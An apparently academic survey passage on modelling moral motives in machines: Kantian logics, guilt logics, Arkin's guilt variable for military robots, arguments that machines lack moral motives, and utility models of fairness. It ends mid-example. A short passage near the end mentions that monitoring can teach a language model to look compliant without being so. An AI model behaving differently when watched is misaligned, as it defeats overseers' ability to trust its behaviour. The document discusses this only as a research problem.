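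B3 also makes it impermissible to get money by making a sincere promise, if we add the fact that some stranger once made a false one. The same rules then imply that Karli cannot rationally expect even a sincere promise to bring in money. A more realistic fact would be that people stop believing promises when most borrowers lie. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse and that the logic, which has only "all" and "some", cannot yet express words like "most".

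Someone must also word the maxim. Olson gives the example of a murderer who describes the act in the maxim as destroying a collection of cells. The description is true, and the maxim might pass the test. Olson concedes that choosing the relevant description may take moral judgement, and the logic was meant to reduce the need for such judgement. The program can forbid a maxim by finding one contradiction, but to permit a maxim it must prove that no contradiction follows, and no general procedure can do this for a logic as expressive as Olson's. By default, the program treats any maxim it cannot prove permissible as impermissible.

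Unlike simple lists of duties, the system judges an action together with its purpose. A surgeon and a murderer may both cut someone with a knife, so a rule against harm would need an exception for surgery. In Olson's logic, the two have different maxims. Cutting willing patients to save their lives still works when every surgeon does it, but murdering a rival for a job does not secure the job when rivals murder each other.

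In this logic, Anna and Clara can also have different maxims. Anna's purpose is "the police leave me alone" and Clara's is "the owner has the wallet". Both maxims pass, since returning wallets would still achieve either purpose if everyone did it. But the formula cannot express Clara's full reason, which is that she owes the wallet to the owner. Olson allows only ordinary facts as purposes, without the operators for "obligatory" and "permissible", so an agent cannot act for the purpose of doing what is obligatory. Olson criticises older systems because they cannot distinguish reducing pollution out of duty from reducing it for public relations, but this logic can properly express only the second motive.

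The logic also has no rule that leads from the verdict to what Karli does. As an account of duty, it covers only the object, which is an action for a purpose. Whoever types in the maxim has to supply the trigger, and whoever builds the rest of the machine has to supply the effect on action.

### Duties that change a plan

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) connect duties to action in a simulated rescue. A user sends a vehicle to fetch a victim, John, who will die if it arrives too late. On the way, it comes near another victim, Sheila. The "utilitarian" version scores possible states, adding 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracting 100 for each death and further points for time and danger. Picking up Sheila adds 50 points, so the detour raises the score whenever it loses fewer than 50 for time and danger. The forecast ends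 when Sheila is on board, so it leaves out John's death if he dies later because of the delay.

The "dutiful" version accepts a detour only if it can still reach John in time. In the example, it drives past Sheila, collects John and then picks up a third victim, Max. It also avoids dangerous terrain where it can. This duty has a trigger (the user's instruction), an object (John) and an effect (ruling out some detours), but it has no ground. If a programmer put an empty box in John's place, the vehicle would protect the instruction to fetch it in the same way.

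### Guilt as a belief

Logicians have tried to define emotions by the beliefs and aims they involve. *A logic for reasoning about counterfactual emotions* (Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2011) defines regret and disappointment by adding what each agent knows to STIT ("seeing to it that"), a logic that describes what agents bring about and what they could have brought about instead. The paper uses a restricted version of STIT because no program can decide every question in the full version for groups of agents.

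Lorini also worked on a definition of guilt, which appears in a paper on apologies, thanks and reproaches by Guiraud, Longin and colleagues (2011), in *The face of emotions*. Let φ stand for any state of affairs. The definitions are:

- an agent is **responsible** for φ if φ is true and, given what everyone else did, the agent could have ensured that it was false;
- an agent **regrets** φ if the agent wants φ to be false and believes that he or she is responsible for it;
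- an agent feels **guilty** about φ if the agent holds as an ideal that φ should be false and believes that he or she is responsible for it.

A driver who parks illegally regrets the fine because he wanted to keep his money and could have parked elsewhere. Someone who accidentally shoots another person feels guilty because she holds herself to an imperative not to kill.

If Clara puts off her trip to the lost-property office and a thief takes the wallet from her bag that night, she meets the definition of guilt, because the owner's loss conflicts with her ideal and she believes she could have prevented it by going that morning. She no longer meets it if she becomes convinced that she could not have saved the wallet. Whether she could in fact have prevented the loss does not matter, which fits people who feel guilty about deaths they could not have prevented.

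The definition ascribes guilt too freely in other cases. Suppose the wallet comes with a locked phone, and typing the right six-digit code would have let Clara ring the owner in time. She knows one of the million codes works, so she believes she could have typed something that would have prevented the loss. By the definition, she feels guilty for not typing it. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) proposes instead to blame people only for what they *knew how* to prevent. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) adds that when people act in turn, responsibility also depends on the order of their decisions.

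According to *Following wrong suggestions* (2019), psychologists have no clear criteria for separating regret from guilt, though some connect guilt more with other people and regret more with oneself. In their logic, Guiraud and her co-authors tie guilt to ideals and regret to goals, so a man who breaks a private vow to get up at six can feel guilty although he has wronged nobody else.

Their logic is also externalist, perhaps unintentionally, because none of its axioms connects an agent's ideals with the agent's goals. Anna can hold as an ideal that she should not keep the wallet, want to keep it, and keep it. Formally, she then feels guilty and rejoices about the same fact, which is realistic. But the axioms also allow an agent who has ideals and never has any goal of living up to them. This is the amoralist whom externalists consider possible, and an internalist would have to add an axiom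 to exclude him.

Guiraud and colleagues state that they formalise only the cognitive structure of emotions, leaving out intensity and bodily feeling. They define precisely what triggers guilt and what it is about, but not how it affects action, since no rule leads from guilt to making amends. They also define apologising as expressing certain beliefs and feelings, which an agent can do without having them.

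### A guilt variable

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) models guilt through its effect on what a military robot may do. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the design and a simulated mission in detail. Before each attack, a component called the ethical governor checks the plan against prohibitions from the laws of war and estimates the harm to civilians. In one simulation, the governor stopped an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site.

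The adaptor takes over after an attack. It compares the actual harm with the governor's estimate, and if the difference exceeds a set margin, it calculates

guilt = a × (β − θ)

and adds the result to a running total. Here β is a weighted sum of the harms, plus an amount for criticism from human operators, and θ is a threshold that someone sets for each robot before the mission. The factor a falls as the mission becomes more important, from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5, so the same deaths produce half as much guilt on a vital mission as on a minor one. Arkin and Ulam adapted the formula from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, who used it to calculate how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation.

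As the total passes successive thresholds, the robot loses its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it loses all of them and can only do work such as reconnaissance. The total never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

The run below uses Arkin and Ulam's weights, which they call arbitrary: 1 for each civilian death, 50 for each level by which civilian deaths exceed what the mission allows, and 25 for each level of excess damage to buildings. The harms and thresholds are invented. The robot's predicted harm is 0 for every attack, a is 0.75, θ is 0, and nobody criticises the robot. It can no longer use its bombs once its guilt exceeds 40, its missiles above 70 and its gun above 100.

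| Attack | Harm | Guilt added | Total | Weapons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bomb) | 1 death, 1 level of excess deaths, 1 level of building damage | 0.75 × (1 + 50 + 25) = 57 | 57 | Missiles, gun |
| 2 (missile) | 1 level of building damage | 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 | 75.75 | Gun |
| 3 (gun) | 1 death, 1 level of excess deaths | 0.75 × (1 + 50) = 38.25 | 114 | None |

If the robot had predicted ten civilian deaths in the first attack, the governor had approved it and exactly ten civilians had died, the guilt variable would not have changed, because the harm matched the estimate. Arkin and Ulam meant guilt to follow only from unintended effects. People also feel guilty about harm they foresaw and accepted, and about wrongs they committed on purpose. Anna, for example, could feel guilty about keeping the wallet even if she had correctly predicted the harm.

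The adaptor has a trigger for guilt and an effect on action, but it does not represent what the guilt is about. A total of 75.75 does not show whether the robot killed someone or damaged buildings, whereas in the logic of emotions an agent is always guilty about something. The effect on action is also narrow, with no counterpart to the urge to make amends in Smits and De Boeck's account of guilt. The prototype does not even correct the estimates that went wrong. Its designers planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but had not built it.

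Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the robot has no inner sense of guilt as a person might. Renaming the "guilt" variable "unexpected damage" would not change the robot's behaviour. The mechanism is a sensible safety device, since a robot whose forecasts keep failing should not go on using its largest bombs. They are less careful about compassion, contending that a robot which strictly obeys the laws of war exhibits it because the laws already contain it. The same reasoning would credit a cash machine with honesty for paying out the right amount.

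Later work gave emotion a larger role. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a project in which a robot's emotional state would help it choose between conflicting Kantian and utilitarian verdicts. Emotion would affect which act the robot treats as right, as well as what it may do after a mistake.

### Would building a Kantian machine be wrong?

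In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that machine ethicists who follow Kant may violate his rules if they succeed in building a Kantian moral agent. White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents the argument as a dilemma. A Kantian moral agent must be rational and free, and a free agent can act immorally. Machine ethicists want a machine that always acts ethically, but if its programming determines everything it does, it is not free and therefore not a Kantian agent.

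Kant's second version of the categorical imperative forbids treating rational beings merely as means. Tonkens thinks engineers who built a free machine would violate it, because they would make the machine to serve human purposes. They would also owe the machine respect and rights like those of human beings, which he assumes they do not want to grant.

Olson's logic would probably not detect this breach. The maxim "I will build a free machine in order to have work done" appears to pass its test, because such machines could still do the work if everyone built them. Tonkens's objection rests on the second version of the imperative, and Olson formalised only the first. Kant held that the versions express the same law, so a program that implements one version but gives results that conflict with another is probably incomplete.

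White accepts that a free machine would have a claim to rights but argues that this is no reason against building it. He holds that Kant's ethics requires us to create autonomous machines. A more modest reply is that Kant forbids treating a person merely as a means. Parents who have a child partly because they want help on the farm do the child no wrong if they also respect it as a person with ends of its own. Makers of a free machine could do the same, but they would have to let it refuse work and could not sell it. Tonkens's objection therefore fails against a maker who is willing to treat the machine as a person, but it still applies to anyone who wants a product.

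None of this affects the programs built so far, since neither Olson's logic nor Arkin and Ulam's robot is free in Kant's sense. *Rightful Machines* distinguishes law from ethics and deliberately proposes a less demanding standard for machines, that of justice. For Kant, people can fulfil duties of justice from any motive, including fear of punishment. By that standard, Anna does everything she owes the owner when she hands in the wallet, and so would a machine that returned wallets without any motive.

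## Arguments that machines lack moral motives, 2007–2026

A machine that returns wallets without any motive may satisfy the demands of justice, but many philosophers think no machine can do more than that. In 2007 Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon wrongly killed a civilian, because neither the commander nor the programmers would have chosen that killing and a machine cannot be held responsible. Several philosophers have since tried to say what the machine lacks. They usually argue that a moral agent needs something, such as feeling or freedom, and that machines don't have it, and critics can dispute either claim.

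### Respect without feeling

The German philosopher Dieter Schönecker published one such argument in 2018 and a revised version in Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). By practical reason he means the power to know and will the good. His argument runs:

1. People know that the moral law binds them only through a moral feeling, respect.
2. Computers have no feelings.
3. Therefore computers cannot know that the moral law binds them, so they have no practical reason.

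The first premise concerns the moral law's authority over us. Schönecker agrees that people use reason to find out what the law requires, and he thinks a computer could run Kant's universal-law test, as Olson's program does. But someone who sees that a false promise fails the test has not yet grasped that she must not make one. Kant thought nobody could deduce this "must" from anything more basic, and he wrote, "What I immediately recognize as a law for me, I cognize with respect." Schönecker concludes that we know the law's authority through respect, which is also part of what moves us to obey it.

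Schönecker supports the second premise with the knowledge argument, which the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a room where everything is black or white. She knows every physical fact about colour and colour vision, but when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that physics leaves out some facts about experience. Schönecker infers that feelings cannot be identical with physical or functional states. He says that we can know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one.

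That last claim does not follow from the story about Mary. If a complete physical description leaves out what an experience is like, then a complete description of a computer would not show whether it has experiences. A scientist who knew only the physics of Mary's brain would find no experience of red there either. Jackson's argument, which he later gave up, therefore gives us equal reason to doubt that computers have feelings and that they lack them.

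Schönecker grants that feelings might arise in a computer, since consciousness presumably evolved from unconscious matter. He thinks this very unlikely, because even a single living cell is extremely complex, while a computer is so primitive that we have no more reason to think it has a mind than a sewing machine does. This reason weakens as machines become more complex. He also argues that respect has its source in reason, which is not part of nature, so a computer with feelings would still lack respect. This second argument would rule out respect in machines of any complexity, but it will persuade only people who already accept Kant's view of reason.

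Kant's theory also includes beings that can act morally without feeling respect for the moral law. A "holy will", such as God's, has no desires that conflict with the law, so it never experiences the law as a command. A computer that always follows a moral algorithm has no conflicting desires either. Schönecker replies that a holy being wills the good, whereas a computer wills nothing, because its states are not about anything. But this reply relies on computers having no will, and no longer on their having no feelings.

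Other Kant scholars reject the first premise. On the more usual interpretation, reason recognises the moral law by itself, and respect is the humbling effect of that recognition on our self-love. If so, a being without feelings could know that the law binds it. This does not show that it would have a motive to obey, because Kant also held that reason moves human beings to act through feeling, and a machine that knew its duty but had no equivalent of respect would be an amoralist.

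Functionalists reject the second premise. They define each mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states, so the same state could exist in a brain or a computer. For them, a machine would have respect if recognising a duty put it into a state that reliably restrained its other aims and led it to act on the duty. Researchers have since reported emotion-like states in a language model, though a state can influence behaviour without playing this whole role. In the same volume, Tobias Schlicht discusses Andrew Brook's proposal that Kant was a functionalist because he stayed neutral about what the mind is made of. Schlicht doubts Kant would have accepted that a mechanism could realise everything the mind does, especially its spontaneity, or power to act from itself.

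### A will that someone else programmed

Spontaneity is central to another Kantian argument:

1. A moral agent's will must give itself the law and not take it from outside.
2. A computer's aims come from its makers, and the laws of physics fix what it does.
3. Therefore a computer cannot be a moral agent.

Kant wrote that if God were the ultimate cause of people's actions, they would be no freer than an automaton built by Jacques de Vaucanson, the eighteenth-century inventor of a mechanical flute player. This would be true even if the automaton could think. Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, applies the comparison to artificial intelligence. She argues that a machine's purposes are those of its makers, and that if it does something they didn't intend, that is an error for them to correct, not a sign that it has a will.

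Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, add that programmers choose rules to please the machine's users. The machine therefore follows what Kant called hypothetical imperatives, which apply only to someone who wants a further end. They conclude that engineers could build at most an "ethical performer" that behaves as a Kantian agent would. Schönecker points out that random events inside a quantum computer would not give a machine freedom in Kant's sense, which is self-government rather than chance.

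Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if everything they do has prior causes. On one common version, people act freely when they respond to reasons and act on values they accept as their own. Clara's parents may have planned for years to make her honest, but her honesty is still her own. Likewise, if a machine responded to reasons and could examine and revise its aims, it would not be unfree merely because its makers helped produce those aims.

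Kantians reject this account of freedom, but they have trouble using physics to separate machines from people. Kant thought that human beings, as parts of nature, are subject to its laws, and that they are free only as they are in themselves, which nobody can observe. Since a brain obeys the laws of physics too, the fact that a computer obeys them cannot settle whether it is free. Fedotova says that human beings are the only known creatures to belong to both nature and this unobservable realm. Kant's evidence that they do was each person's awareness of the moral law, and nobody can check from outside whether a machine has that awareness.

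The argument is stronger if it leaves out the physics. Some compatibilists think responsibility depends partly on how a person came to have their values, so they would not hold someone responsible for values that a surgeon implanted overnight. A machine whose makers can rewrite its values at any time is more like that patient than like Clara. This objection is weaker for machines whose makers keep less control.

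### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons even on the assumption that their decisions would be as good as a soldier's. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a reply to them, describes this as one of the well-known arguments against such weapons. Its steps are:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death should be able to act for the right reasons.
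2. To act for a reason, an agent needs certain mental attitudes, such as a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, or the attitude of taking a fact to count in favour of an act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. Therefore machines cannot act for the right reasons, even when they do the right thing, and there is a serious moral objection to letting them decide whom to kill.

Purves and his co-authors support the first premise by comparing the weapon with two soldiers. One obeys the laws of war but fights from racial hatred, and the other is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending either of them to war, even if neither ever shot the wrong person. Purves and his co-authors do not claim that the objection is always decisive. Unlike an ordinary landmine, which does not choose its victims, a landmine that could tell soldiers from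 civilians would choose them without the right reasons. It might still be an improvement if it killed fewer civilians.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who often act well but can also act from hatred or revenge. A machine with no motives cannot act for a wrong reason. The paper may weaken the case against the weapons, but it accepts that machines have no moral motives.

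Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, challenges that assumption by arguing that an agent can have beliefs, desires and intentions without feeling anything. Someone can believe for years that Switzerland is a country without any accompanying experience, and a teacher can want a marker to write on the board without feeling a longing for it. Semler says that if a machine helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right, it acts for a moral reason.

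She sets three conditions for responding to moral reasons. The agent must notice morally relevant facts, treat them as counting for or against an act, and be able to change its decision accordingly. For example, an agent dividing money between two people should be able to change its decision if it learns that one has stolen from the other. She does not mention consciousness in any of these conditions.

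Semler's reply succeeds against the claim that lacking consciousness is enough to prevent a machine from acting for reasons. It does not show that any existing machine has beliefs and desires, and Semler does not claim that current systems even have moral concepts. Smith's complaint about fetishism also applies to the machine in Semler's example, though a designer could instead give it an aim about the stranger's welfare. That would leave the question of whether the stranger's welfare can matter to something that feels nothing.

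### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, answers that it cannot. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experiences. It would cry out on touching a hot stove and pull its hand away, but nothing would hurt. Véliz calls algorithms a kind of functional moral zombie, and she argues:

1. To understand what it means to inflict pain, one must have felt pain.
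2. Entities that do not feel cannot value anything, and those that do not value anything cannot act for moral reasons.
3. Algorithms do not feel.
4. Therefore algorithms are not moral agents.

An algorithm's "values", on this view, are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number to show how much each one weighs.

Semler answers the first premise by arguing that we also have a concept of pain that does not come from our own experience, and that we use this concept when other people are hurt. Someone who had never felt pain could still know that people want to avoid it, that it changes how they act and that causing it is bad. That would be enough to know what they owe other people. She also points out that philosophers who discuss Mary usually assume that she can already talk and reason about red before she leaves the room, because she has the concept, and that she learns what red looks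 like only when she leaves.

Following the philosopher Alison Hills, Semler describes moral understanding as a set of abilities that go beyond having the right concepts, such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. A machine could have these abilities without consciousness. Some philosophers demand a richer, embodied understanding of moral life, but Semler doubts that most people would meet that standard.

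The second premise is harder to answer. Véliz says that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of reasons. Semler replies that people sometimes make moral decisions without feeling this pull, or against their strongest feelings. This shows that people can sometimes act rightly without the feeling, but they have felt it on other occasions, so their moral concern may still depend on a capacity to feel.

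Semler has a better reply in the theory of desire. Many philosophers now accept the Humean account, on which a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. The main alternative ties desire to pleasure, but if getting what one wants causes pleasure, that pleasure is presumably distinct from the desire that came before it.

Clara's zombie twin would do whatever Clara does, in any circumstances. The twin has Clara's motive if a motive is whatever produces this pattern of action, but lacks it by definition if a motive must include felt concern. The zombie story therefore shows what the two sides disagree about, but gives neither of them new evidence.

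### A life behind the words

Sparrow (2021) moved from responsibility to the nature of ethics in *Why machines cannot be moral*. He imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

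Sparrow thinks Adam's behaviour is a caricature of moral reasoning. There is nothing shallow about using an app to calculate a mortgage or trusting a good mechanic to diagnose an engine, because anyone competent could solve those problems for us. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues:

1. A moral decision belongs to a particular person, who cannot hand it over and who may feel remorse for it.
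2. The weight of a moral claim depends partly on whether the speaker's life and character stand behind it.
3. Machines have no lives of the kind that could give their words such weight, and we cannot make sense of their feeling remorse.
4. Therefore machines have no moral authority and cannot be ethical.

The second premise explains why the same sentence can be profound when a wise person says it and banal on a tea towel. Sparrow adds that we use people's faces, voices and bodies, as well as their histories, to judge whether they mean what they say. We have no such way to tell a wise machine from a foolish one, so he thinks neither word applies to machines. At best, a machine's moral advice, like a book's, can help us frame a problem, but we remain responsible for what we do.

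The case does show that Adam should not have handed the decision over. He would have been just as shallow if he had unthinkingly obeyed a letter from a wise uncle, so his mistake does not depend on the adviser being a machine. Moral authority is also different from a moral motive. Clara might be 19, with little experience and no authority on anything, and still return the wallet because she owes it to the owner.

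Remorse is more closely connected to motive. Sparrow says that nothing a machine produces could remove our doubt about whether it really feels remorse, whereas we do not normally have this doubt about other people. This concerns observers' evidence, and a machine could feel remorse that nobody can recognise. Sparrow would reply that talk of remorse makes sense only where we can tell real remorse from false. He allows that we might recognise remorse in a machine that had an expressive body and shared our daily life, but he suspects that it would then be unclear whether it was a machine. If nothing with such a life counts as a machine, then "machines cannot be moral" is true partly because of how he uses the word "machine".

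### Sampling and commitment

In June 2026 the engineer Joseph Keshet applied a similar idea to language models. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. To do this, an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
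4. Language models have neither such states nor this capacity.
5. Therefore they are not morally responsible.

Keshet illustrates the second premise with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. But a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought that means something to her, and she can discover that she was wrong. Someone who intends to keep a promise can likewise recognise later that she failed.

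His title refers to how a language model produces text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and a program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model advising whether to return a wallet gives "return" a probability of 0.8 and "keep" 0.2, it will recommend keeping the wallet about one time in five. Keshet is right that this is no more a choice than rolling a die is.

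But the model does not need randomness. If engineers set the program always to take the most probable word, the model will recommend returning the wallet every time. The important question is whether the calculation that made "return" more probable responds to the owner's claim. Keshet argues that the calculation reflects only statistical patterns in language, because models learn to predict the next word in human text, and sampling plays no part in their training. This describes the first stage of training, but many current models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they sample their own answers and are adjusted according to the reward each answer receives. This does not prove commitment, but it does mean that next-word prediction alone does not explain everything that shapes what these models do.

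A functionalist would add that we could also describe a person's brain as cells that fire with certain probabilities, without mentioning promises. Keshet answers that behaving the same way does not prove that a system's states mean anything to it. That is true, but he needs the stronger claim that they mean nothing to it. He supports this claim mainly with older arguments that a system cannot get meaning from manipulating symbols alone, and functionalists have long disputed those arguments.

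One of his claims is easier to test. He says a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, defend breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. Researchers can show a model both answers and see whether it revises one and sticks to the revision. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes a related argument that military robots will certainly make mistakes and should therefore be able to interpret blame and respond to it. A robot that corrected its conduct after being blamed would have one ability that answerable people have, though it might still not regard the conduct as its own.

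### Psychopaths and appearances

The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in *Moral appearances* (2010) that if morality depends on emotions, current robots cannot be moral, because they lack consciousness, mental states and feelings. In his view, they could at most follow rules, and would be dangerous in the way psychopaths are.

The comparison with psychopaths is only partly fair. Studies disagree about how well psychopaths judge right and wrong, and much of the danger they pose comes from impulses and selfish aims that a robot need not have. Semler also discusses the argument that moral agency requires affective empathy, or sharing another person's feelings, because psychopaths have little of it despite being good at working out what others feel. She answers that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may lack some other capacity. A robot with no selfish aims might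 be safer than a psychopath, but if it also had no concern for anyone, only its rules would protect people in cases its designers had not foreseen.

Coeckelbergh pointed out that human morality relies on appearances, since we never look inside a friend to check whether her sympathy is real. He concluded that robots that learned to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral might take part in our moral life as "quasi-moral" agents. Other philosophers object that such robots would deceive people, for example when caring for the elderly.

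We can rely on appearances among people because most people who look sorry are sorry, and people who are sorry usually try to behave better. Psychopaths can exploit this by faking remorse. If engineers train a robot to look sorry, its expression is evidence of that training and may not predict what it will do next. Its appearance would be a reasonable guide only if the same state produced both its apology and its later efforts to make amends. Functionalists would then begin to credit the robot with more than the appearance of remorse.

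### Formal systems or present machines

The table shows which machines each argument would exclude if its premises were true.

| Argument | What the machine lacks | Machines it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom (Fedotova; Manna and Nath) | A will that gives itself the law | Any machine whose aims come from its makers |
| Moral feeling (Schönecker) | Respect for the moral law | Any machine without feelings |
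| Right reasons (Purves and co-authors) | Attitudes such as belief and desire | Any machine without such attitudes |
| Moral zombies (Véliz) | Feeling, and therefore values | Any machine without feelings |
| Moral authority (Sparrow) | A life, face and body like ours | Any machine that does not live among us as people do |
| Commitment (Keshet) | States that mean something to it, and ownership of its acts | Today's language models and similar systems |
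| Emotion (Coeckelbergh) | Consciousness, mental states and feelings | The robots of 2010 |

Most of these arguments leave open the possibility of a different machine to which they would not apply. In *Can artificial intelligences be moral agents?*, Brożek and Janik (2019) do so explicitly. They argue that a machine could come closer than any human to the ideal agent of Kantian or utilitarian theory, but that real moral practice depends on emotion, culture and intuition. They conclude that machines do not qualify as moral agents "at the current stage of their development", but that people are more likely to recognise them as such the better they become at taking part in moral practices.

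An argument against all formal systems would have to show that following rules is never enough, whatever the rules or the machine. Schönecker considers one such argument, based on Kant's power of judgement. To apply a rule, we have to judge that a case falls under it. If that judgement needed a second rule, we would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end, so at some point we must judge without a rule. Computers have only rules, so on this argument they would lack judgement. Schönecker declines to defend the argument, because quick human judgements may also follow rules we are unaware of. He also doubts that the lack of an "I" alone prevents computers from thinking, since a control unit might be enough to combine information.

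Purves and his co-authors made another argument of this kind, based on McDowell's view that morality cannot be codified. They reasoned that if moral judgement does not consist in following a list of rules, nobody can program it. Semler answers that this objection applies to only one way of programming machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. Guarini's network, for example, did not work from a list of moral rules.

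A formal description of a motive is not a motive. A running machine, however, is a physical object, and the dispute is about whether the right organisation would be enough to give it moral motives. Functionalists think it would. Schönecker and Véliz think the machine would also need experiences, because without them it would lack something felt.

### If the arguments are right

Suppose that machines do lack moral motives. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had proposed in 2004 that they could be moral agents anyway. As Fedotova explains, their agents need only three properties:

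- interactivity, which means that the agent and its surroundings affect each other;
- autonomy, which means that it can change its own state without an outside cause;
- adaptability, which means that it can change the rules by which it does so.

On one account, an agent is moral if its actions can cause moral good or evil. If we watched a hospital through a camera that showed only what is done to the patients, we might see one agent cure a patient and another kill one. We wouldn't know which was human and which was a machine, but both would count as moral agents.

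Fedotova objects that the definition ignores what an agent intends. Under it, someone who helps a patient by accident does moral good, and so does someone who helps while trying to do harm. The definition is still useful for tracking harm done by machines that nobody fully controls. But it does not distinguish Anna from Clara, so it sets aside the question of moral motivation.

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) accepts that language models have no moral agency and asks when people could still trust them with decisions that affect others. He proposes ten criteria for their behaviour, including acting in line with widely shared moral norms, adjusting to context, staying true to their stated values under pressure and accepting correction. He illustrates them by having ChatGPT-4o reason through dilemmas faced by an imaginary self-driving public bus. Since a model's explanation may not reflect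 how it reached its answer, he judges explanations by whether people can understand and assess them.

This is a sensible standard for many purposes, and it can be applied without a theory of consciousness. But Anna would pass any honesty test held in front of a camera. Likewise, Brophy notes that monitoring can teach a model to look compliant without being so. Testers can reduce this problem by varying the circumstances, including whether the system has any sign that it is being watched, but they cannot try every case. Some knowledge of what drives a system's behaviour would therefore help even someone who cared only about the behaviour.

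In 2019, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued that companies should stop developing artificial moral agents commercially until someone offers better reasons for building them. They found the reasons that machine ethicists give, such as preventing harm and earning public trust, inadequate. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan published a rebuttal, and Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, examine both sides from the standpoint of Aristotle's ethics.

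Some of the arguments above support part of this policy. Sparrow holds that if machines cannot be ethical, designers and users must answer for whatever the machines do. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use artificial intelligence at all where the stakes are high and nobody can foresee the moral problems that will arise. In Kim and Schönecker's volume, Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker argue that Kantians are permitted to prevent robots, but not human beings, from becoming moral agents. They also hold that letting autonomous robots kill people would violate human dignity.

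Developers can most easily refuse to build moral agents when a machine has a narrow task. A lawnmower can stop when a child comes near without reasoning about the value of life. Refusing is harder with a general assistant, which will face moral questions whether or not its makers want it to judge them. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that the major laboratories want machines that are both generally intelligent and good, and that such machines will have to make their own moral judgements. If so, developers who accept that their systems have no moral motives must still decide what those systems should aim for when making moral judgements.

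## Moral motives as payoffs and rewards, 2013–2026

Economists can model a moral motive without deciding whether the agent feels anything. They describe the agent with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it, and add the motive as an extra term. Hutcheson had inferred people's benevolence from the good they did, whereas economists assume a motive, calculate what someone who had it would choose, and compare the result with what people do in experiments. Engineers can use the same terms to set a reward, the number a learning system receives after acting and is trained to increase.

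### Unequal shares

An influential forerunner of these models concerns fairness. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assumed that some people are purely selfish and others dislike unequal outcomes. In a game for two, the utility of a person who receives x while the other player receives y is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The α term applies when the person is behind, and the β term when the person is ahead. Someone with a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer player, because the gift narrows the gap by two dollars. Someone who is behind and has an α of 4 would pay a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, since people generally mind being behind more than being ahead.

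They applied the formula to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any offer above zero. But if the sum is $10 and the responder's α is 1, an offer of $2 gives her a utility of 2 − (8 − 2) = −4, so she rejects it. An offer of $4 gives her 4 − (6 − 4) = 2, so she accepts. This fits the experiments, in which most proposers offer 40% to 50% of the sum, almost nobody offers less than 20%, and responders often reject low offers.

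The α term resembles envy, and only the β term looks like a moral motive. That motive is narrow, because it depends only on how the person's own payoff compares with other people's. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that intentions matter too, but left them out of the formula to keep it usable for markets and large groups. Under the formula, Clara also has no reason to return a wallet to an owner richer than she is, since returning it would put her further behind.

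### If the other player did the same

In 2013 the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a motive closer to Kant's universal law. They called an agent who has it *Homo moralis*. Let π(x, y) be the payoff to someone who does x while the other player does y. The agent's utility is

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first part is what she actually gets, and the second is what she would get if the other player acted as she does. The weight κ (kappa) is her degree of morality. At 0 she is purely selfish, and at 1 she considers only the second part.

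In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Let both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Nora is a *Homo moralis*, and her choice depends on what she expects:

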